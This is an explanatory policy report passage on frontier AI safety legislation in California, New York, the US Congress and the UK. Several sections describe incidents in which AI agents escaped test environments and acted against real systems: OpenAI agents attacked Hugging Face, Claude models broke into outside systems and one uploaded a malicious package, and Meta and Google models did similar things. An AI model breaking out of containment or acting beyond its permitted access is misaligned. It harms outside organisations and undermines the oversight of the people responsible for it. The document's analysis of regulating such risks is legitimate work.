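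Legislators removed the independent audits from SB 53, leaving almost nothing of the recommendation on outside evaluation. Amendments on 5 September also narrowed the reporting rule for stolen or altered model weights. Companies would have had to report any theft or alteration that could create a safety risk, but now must report one only if someone dies or is injured. A theft could therefore go unreported until the thief had used the model to hurt someone, too late for a warning to be of much use.

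Wiener's communications director said the amendments came out of discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade association. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who was behind individual edits, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer these questions". The experts' part of the process is much better documented than the bargaining that followed.

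Some late changes weakened the bill, but at least one strengthened it. The number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe fell from 100 to 50 after Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, questioned Wiener about the higher figure.

### How legislators and companies lined up

SB 1047 passed its first Senate vote 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute. Nearly every Republican senator must therefore have supported the bill or abstained.

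SB 53 passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025 and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 Assembly members in favour, perhaps because members can add their votes after the roll call. Democrats held three-quarters of the seats in each chamber and could have passed the bill alone. LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* classes it as partisan because both of its legislative sponsors were Democrats. But at least 13 of the Assembly's 20 Republicans and at least two of the Senate's ten did not vote against it. FastDemocracy lists Diane Dixon, a Republican who had asked Wiener how anyone could know the bill would not stifle innovation, among the members in favour.

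Industry opposition had softened since 2024, but Anthropic was the only major developer to publicly support SB 53. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that a company following federal or international frameworks should count as complying with California's rules. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a super PAC to oppose AI regulation.

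The legislature passed both bills comfortably, so its votes cannot explain why only one became law. The decision that changed was Newsom's.

### Did the report change the governor's mind?

The best evidence for the report's influence is the order of events. Newsom commissioned it when he vetoed SB 1047, Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it, and Newsom signed the bill. Rejecting a bill built on his own experts' advice would have been awkward. The report also gave Wiener a reason to drop parts of SB 1047 that the group had not endorsed, such as the kill switch, without appearing to give in to the industry.

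In his veto message, Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it covered only large, expensive models and ignored how people used them. SB 53 also covers only models trained with enormous computing power, and its main duties apply only to the richest companies. Newsom signed it anyway, which is a reason to doubt that this objection was decisive. The two decisions can be defended as consistent, but only because SB 53's duties are lighter, since a narrow scope matters less when a law mainly requires companies to disclose information than when it imposes audits and shutdown requirements.

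Outside evaluation is a more direct test, because the report's position on it conflicted with the industry's interests. The experts considered it essential, but it was dropped from SB 53. The revenue threshold and the narrower whistleblower protections also departed from the experts' position in favor of lighter regulation. The duties that survived were mostly ones the leading companies had already accepted in principle at Seoul. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as both adopting key elements of the report and stepping back from SB 1047's mandates.

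Narrower duties therefore probably explain more of the different outcome than the report does. The report seems to have influenced California's choice of a disclosure-based law, while bargaining decided how much verification stayed in it. Nobody can say whether Newsom would have signed a bill this modest in 2024, because the legislature never sent him one. Evidence of risk had also grown in the meantime, and Congress had still not passed its own law.

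### New York passed a law without an expert group

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, days before the California group published its final report. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote the bill without a governor-commissioned study like California's. Comparing the two states makes it easier to judge whether California needed its experts.

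The version that passed was stronger than SB 53 in several respects. Companies would have had to report an incident that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The state could inspect redacted parts of a safety plan, except where federal law protected them, and fines could reach $30 million for repeat violations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and gained an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

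A state legislature evidently does not need an expert group to pass a frontier AI law. It is less clear whether Hochul would have signed one without California's example. SB 53 was already law by then, and matching it kept companies from facing two very different sets of rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, credits the law with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Several of the guide's writers, including Singer and Cuéllar, had worked on the California report and have an interest in its legacy. SB 53 also came too late to have inspired the original RAISE Act bill, so California could only have influenced it later, in the negotiations with Hochul.

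Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, which compares all three states. The governors of California and New York both signed versions with much smaller fines than earlier versions of the bills, even though California had an expert report.

### The laws in 2026

New York's act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so only California's has been tested. In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Because SB 53 holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, such a dispute can depend on how a company worded its promises.

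The summer's breach of Hugging Face was a much harder test of SB 53. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack, which began during an internal test. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. SB 53 covers only a few kinds of incident. Most involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the category for models that deceive their developers excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

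Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress at the time, but the texts partly support him. SB 1047, like the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, treated a model acting without a user's request as a possible safety incident if the action increased the risk of critical harm. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thinks the federal government is the right regulator.

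The breach also showed a drawback of dropping the audits, which could have let the state decide what investigators would examine. Instead, OpenAI chose to let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and set the limits itself. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregular behaviour as early as May, and they agreed not to judge its safeguards or its response. An audit law might not have prevented the attack, since an annual audit can easily miss a problem that develops over a few weeks.

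Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California for more regulation. This weakens the argument that the risks were hypothetical, though it does not prove that the company had been wrong about the earlier bill.

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He accused the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta is relying on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which long predates frontier AI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face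 hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The lawsuit follows the working group's advice to use existing legal powers where they fit. It also suggests that SB 53 was not the most useful tool for the first serious incident since it took effect. Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a first step. They want California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to increase the supply of outside evaluators. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and another of the guide's writers has since joined the office that receives the incident reports.

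California legislators introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI systems that improve themselves when their new session opened in December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Bonta and a state senator have separately proposed "speed limits" on AI development. A federal law that overrides state rules could block some of these proposals. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any that pass.

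## Bipartisan forums, task forces and negotiations in the US Congress

Congress began discussing frontier AI before California's legislature voted on it, but has not passed a frontier safety law. Since 2023, members of both parties have together held closed forums, run a House task force and negotiated bills. The forums and the task force produced broad recommendations, most of which led to no further action. The negotiations of 2026 have produced much more detailed texts, and disagreement over them has usually centered on preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

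### The Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, organised nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings could not teach senators about AI quickly enough, so the four senators invited more than 150 experts to speak in private. Reporters could not attend, but the organisers published written statements from participants.

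More than 60 senators attended the first forum, where the guests included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, union leaders and civil rights campaigners. Schumer asked the guests whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised a hand. They could agree easily because nobody had to say what the role should be. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Elizabeth Warren objected that such powerful executives should have answered questions in public.

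Later forums covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, and national security. The eighth covered the most extreme risks. Its guests included Bengio and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers such fears overblown, also attended.

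In May 2024 the four senators published their conclusions as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the roadmap. They wanted the government to work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI innovation. On safety, they asked Senate committees to work out when developers should have to get a model evaluated before releasing it. They did not propose an answer themselves, and the committees were not obliged to take up the question.

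The safety measure that came closest to becoming law in that Congress was a bill to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent. Young, one of the four organisers, sponsored it with Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. More than 45 technology organisations supported the idea, according to the committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The committee approved the bill in July 2024 as part of a set of bipartisan AI bills that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called a "landmark package". The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The institute has since been renamed and still has no statute of its own.

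### The House task force

The House had started its own process in February 2024, when the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed 12 members to a task force on AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Don Beyer, a Democratic member, hoped it would "develop real, practicable ideas", according to the Gazette Leader's *Rep. Beyer tapped for bipartisan task force on AI*.

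The task force published its report in December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Its 15 main subjects included agriculture and intellectual property, but not catastrophic risk from frontier models. The members favoured an incremental approach in which existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields. They said Congress could use preemption, but warned that it raised complicated legal and policy problems and recommended further study. Neither the forums nor the task force had produced a frontier safety rule that was ready for Congress to pass.

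The task force may have mattered more for the people it brought together. Obernolte later wrote the main House bill of 2026, which the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes as building on bipartisan legislation developed under the task force. Beyer and Sara Jacobs, another Democratic member, later wrote a competing bill with a Republican who had not served on the task force. But the party leaders had picked members who were already interested in AI, some of whom would probably have written bills anyway.

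One AI bill did become law in this period, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires websites to remove them. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, and only two members of the House voted against it. The harm was easy to see, victims could testify, and large technology companies supported the bill. Cruz and Klobuchar had none of these advantages when they tried to negotiate a frontier safety bill the following year.

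### How preemption became the main bargaining point

AI companies would rather follow one national set of rules than fifty state ones. In May 2025 House Republicans went further and proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no new federal safety duties for developers in return. They put the ban in a large tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it to apply only to states that took certain federal broadband money.

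Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried that the ban would stop states from protecting children online and protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a shorter ban, then abandoned that deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Fewer senators opposed preemption than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the ban was clearly going to fail. But the vote did show that the Senate would not override state laws without getting something in return.

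On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them, and asked his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws in California and New York remained in place. Rep. Don Beyer, a co-chair of the AI Caucus, replied that states were "wisely taking the lead" because Congress had been slow to act (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order*, 2025).

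By the start of 2026, each side therefore had something the other wanted. Companies and the White House wanted relief from state laws, which Congress could reliably give them. Supporters of regulation wanted federal duties on developers, but could not pass them alone because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The obvious bargain was to trade federal duties for relief from state laws. Even Sen. Marsha Blackburn later proposed such a deal. According to a summary from her office, her proposal would have required large developers to manage catastrophic risks and report on their models, while preempting state laws on the same subject.

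The terms were harder to agree on than the principle. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Companies gain more from a ceiling, but states lose more authority. The dispute also divides each party. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*, many federal lawmakers favour preemption, while many state lawmakers want to keep their autonomy. On the right, the White House opposes "cumbersome regulation", but a group led by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, wants the government to test and approve potentially dangerous models before release.

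### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state laws, and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, the Institute for Law & AI recounts. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, prompted her to join. If so, the announcement did more than a forum had to bring the two together. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that Trahan's participation gave the effort bipartisan legitimacy, but that neither she nor Obernolte had a leadership role on the committee that would have to approve the bill.

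On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members from each party. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. They would also have to hire private "independent verification organisations", licensed by the government, to assess whether their safeguards were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed safety institute, would run this system. Its authorised budget would be $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

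In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. One Californian law, for example, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the draft would have removed that duty for smaller developers. Another requires large AI services to mark the images, sound and video they generate, and the draft would have replaced part of it with voluntary standards. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. Roll Call found that the text did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

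The House Democratic Commission on AI, from Trahan's own party, opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn the existing minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. His group had already started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. The White House was unhappy for the opposite reason, since it had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

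Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject. The bill replaced the single revenue threshold with three tiers, the upper two based on revenue and on spending on AI development over the previous three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what each would have to do:

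| Tier | Which developers | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
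| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organisation, with access to unredacted records at any time |

The tiers would cover a company that spends heavily on frontier models before earning much from them, which a revenue threshold would miss. But the bill set a loose standard for the verification organisations, which would have to judge whether a developer had reduced its risks enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected enormous benefits could justify considerable danger, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree. The very large developers would also choose and pay the organisations that assessed them. The bill included licensing and a yearly report to Congress on the organisations' independence to limit this conflict of interest.

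The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk would have to involve weapons, serious crimes by the model, or a model escaping control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the courts. Ignoring an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

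The drafters also narrowed preemption. States would no longer be able to impose their own duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on a general law against unfair competition, so it could probably have gone ahead even if the FRONTIER Act had been in force.

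Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, credited the changes to researchers, experts and civil society advocates who had commented on the June draft. "That process worked," he said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause after critics objected to it, which supports his account. Americans for Responsible Innovation agreed that the bill was better than the draft, but still opposed the bill's preemption clause. It also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations, although the June draft had banned retaliation against them.

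### The AI agent incidents of summer 2026

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were finishing their bill in July when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack made the bill's subject front-page news.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed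 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the bill's list of reportable events included "loss of control" and the summary listed no requirement that anyone be hurt. California officials decided that the attack did not qualify under their own law. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, another of the Democratic sponsors, pressed for the bill to include rules on containing models during tests and for a markup in September. A markup is the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

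Other members responded with their own bills. In August George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed monitoring how well frontier systems can carry out AI research by themselves. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, cites the July breakout. Lieu promoted a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require a human-operated "kill switch" for AI systems.

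In the Senate, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed stricter rules in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced AI system unless they took part. A year later they wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote, arguing that the incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, links the burst of activity to public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI about the existential risks of the companies' products.

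Several of these proposals, including Hawley and Blumenthal's, predate the summer. Their texts came out of years of discussion, and the incidents gave their sponsors a reason to ask for a vote. Earlier meetings probably could not have contributed more than the texts, since Solender notes that cross-party lawmaking in Congress now happens most often in response to crises.

### What stopped the Senate talks

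The most important negotiations took place in the Senate, because the people involved could schedule a vote. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz and Klobuchar were working on a bill about catastrophic risks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

The senators never published a text, so the terms come from Senate aides and others who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block the release of a model it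 judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

The negotiators could not agree on who would test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Stan describes this as the main dispute in the talks. It affects the rest of the bill, because officials who have to rely on a company's own tests will find it hard to prove that a model is unsafe, and without proof they can make little use of a power to block releases. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported more generally that senators were divided over how far to go.

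Time was also short. Cruz had cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. According to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), the window for passing anything before the November elections was "essentially shut" by 16 September. The House was about to leave for six weeks, and Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI before then. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation". On 14 September Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", which probably made Republican senators less willing to take a political risk for the bill.

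On the same day that Everett and Gold described the closing window, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders. They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Malo Bourgon, who had attended the forum on extreme risks three years earlier, signed as an individual. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The coalition was broader than those AI safety groups usually assemble. But the third demand would have removed what Republicans and companies stood to gain from the bargain, so meeting it might have lost as many votes as it won.

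By 29 September the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. Cruz said this frustrated him, and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election.

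These accounts suggest that the talks failed mainly over government testing, with too little time left to find a compromise, but they do not establish who was to blame. Cruz said only that the two sides disagreed, Klobuchar made her public statement before the talks collapsed, and the more detailed accounts come from unnamed aides and a lobbyist who had their own interests in the outcome.

### The executive branch acted without a new law

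While Congress argued over a power to stop AI models, the Trump administration had already used such a power. It had done so even though its executive order of early June 2026 only invited developers to share their models before release and said it created no licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that these decisions amount to a licensing system. A company may be free to refuse an early review, but it knows that the government can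 take its product off the market.

The administration also worked out the details with far fewer people than Congress consulted. It shared an outline of the framework with a handful of technology companies but did not publish the specifics. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and the right asked for them, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, The Information reported. In December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

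The executive branch is faster than Congress. It restricted two models within days of the order, while Congress has spent more than three years without passing a comparable law. But companies do not know in advance what would make the government act, the public cannot check whether it applies the same standard to every developer, and the next president could drop the arrangement. The FRONTIER Act would have addressed the first two problems by requiring written findings, time limits, hearings and reports to Congress. It would also have made its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have given companies some protection from arbitrary decisions, but would not have limited powers that officials use on other grounds.

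Politico reported in October that Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the models, and the companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also preempt some state AI laws.

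Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model. The second criticism partly applies to the FRONTIER Act too, because it set similar thresholds for emergency orders and gave federal officials no other way to act against an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" that it had promoted since June. It had good reason to want clear limits on the government's power, because its best models had just been off the market for 19 days.

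### After the November election

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and the coming change has already affected what members are willing to propose. On 19 November, 26 House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that can promote bills but cannot pass them. Whitesides chairs it with Beyer and Moran. Seven members are Republicans, which *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) describes as surprising given the White House's opposition to heavy regulation.

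The caucus will propose, comment on and endorse bills. When a serious incident happens, it will also quickly bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief members. Whitesides said that most other groups in the House either educate members or write legislation within one party. The briefings could help because members had to learn about the summer's incidents from the companies involved. But the caucus's 26 members are only 6% of the House and chose to join, so their views are still weak evidence of what the rest of the House would support.

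The same day, Beyer, Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy announced the outline of a SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They had turned it into a discussion draft by early December. Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

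| Proposal | Testing and audits | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | Mandatory federal testing programme | No release by developers that refuse to take part | No preemption |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Outside audits; licensed private verification | Court injunctions against developers that break the rules | Preempts laws on AI development for three years |
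| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Yearly audits of large developers; licensed private verification of the largest | Temporary orders if catastrophe is imminent | Preempts duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Senate talks (September 2026) | Disputed | Government may block a release; company may go to court | Preempts state AI laws |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (by December 2026) | Private verification; no binding federal safety standards | Government may block dangerous models | Stronger laws survive |
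| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Private verification | No release without government approval | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Government evaluators inside companies; binding federal standards | Commerce secretary may block a release | Stronger laws survive |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Klobuchar had demanded in September, because government staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them. The regulator could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep people meaningfully involved in AI development. Hashim and colleagues think the regulator could use this to ban fully automated AI research. They consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to come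 into effect.

The bills lost Republican support as they grew stronger. Three Republicans had sponsored the original FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking, and Maloy is the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues call the disappearance of preemption from all three bills a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It may equally mean that Democrats expect to control the agenda and see less reason to offer concessions at the start of negotiations.

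Democrats will still need some Republican votes to pass AI bills. All the bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic committee chairs will then be able to hold hearings and markups that Republicans put off, and Lieu has suggested that his party create a bipartisan select committee on AI. But most legislation will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump will still be able to veto it. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

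The election therefore makes a frontier safety bill much more likely to reach a vote, but does less to help it become law. Republicans who want a single national standard still have a reason to negotiate, and some form of preemption remains the most obvious concession to offer them. Another serious incident or the administration's use of its own powers could also change their position. A company that fears an unexplained order to withdraw its best model may come to prefer a law with published rules and a right of appeal.

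## Cross-party briefings and committees in the UK Parliament

Britain's governing Labour Party has a majority in the House of Commons, so it could pass frontier AI rules without the cross-party votes that supporters of such rules need in the US Congress. It promised rules in 2024 but has not introduced a bill. Since late 2024 the campaign group ControlAI has tried to build pressure for one by briefing parliamentarians individually, and in autumn 2026 two cross-party committees also demanded new laws. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international safeguards on AI but did not announce a British law to regulate frontier developers.

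### A promise without a bill

Labour promised binding regulation in its manifesto and made a similar commitment in the 2024 King's Speech, which set out the new government's legislative plans. Rough explains that the government has since relied on other measures, such as summits and the AI Security Institute. In September 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under this approach, a medical regulator can deal with an AI tool that diagnoses patients, but no regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model during training.

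Most parliamentarians have little direct power over how frontier AI is governed. The government controls most of the time in the Commons, and backbenchers (MPs who are neither ministers nor opposition spokespeople) rarely get a bill through without its support. They can, however, propose amendments to government bills, ask questions and request debates. Cross-party select committees can question witnesses and make recommendations. The government normally has two months to reply, but it does not have to accept the recommendations.

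The House of Lords can revise and delay most bills, but the Commons usually prevails. In October 2026 a Labour peer, Lord Nagaraju, asked whether the Lords would try out a regular slot for questions about AI because the technology was developing so quickly. The answer recorded by UK Parliament was that the committee in charge of procedure had no plans to do so and that existing procedures were flexible.

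### How ControlAI recruits supporters

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human intellectual abilities, because it might cause human extinction. Its staff started approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no existing contacts among them. About three of its nine to 15 staff do this work.

ControlAI writes to a parliamentarian to ask for a meeting, online or in person, where it explains the risk of extinction from AI and asks them to sign a short statement. It publishes the names of those who agree, encourages signatories to speak publicly about the issue, and offers help with debates, amendments and bills. ControlAI has also written a complete bill with help from lawyers, which it presented to the prime minister's office and is offering to any MP willing to introduce it.

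ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It contrasts specialised AI, which can improve science and public services, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

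This wording makes the statement easier to sign, especially for Labour members, whose own party made the promise. The statement does not mention a ban, so signing it does not show that a member supports ControlAI's main aim. Signing is still a public commitment, and members may have to defend linking their names to the risk of human extinction.

Members of the public can also write to their representatives using ControlAI's website. About a quarter of the 200,000 people on its mailing list live in Britain, and they have sent more than 10,000 emails. These emails probably produced only five to ten signatures.

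### The evaluation of May 2026

These figures come from an evaluation that a writer using the name lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good. They disclosed a conflict of interest, as both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluation recommends giving the campaign more money.

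By 5 May 2026, about sixteen months after the first approaches, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and reported that about 48.5% of the members it met went on to sign. This rate excludes members who supported the campaign before their meeting and those who signed without one.

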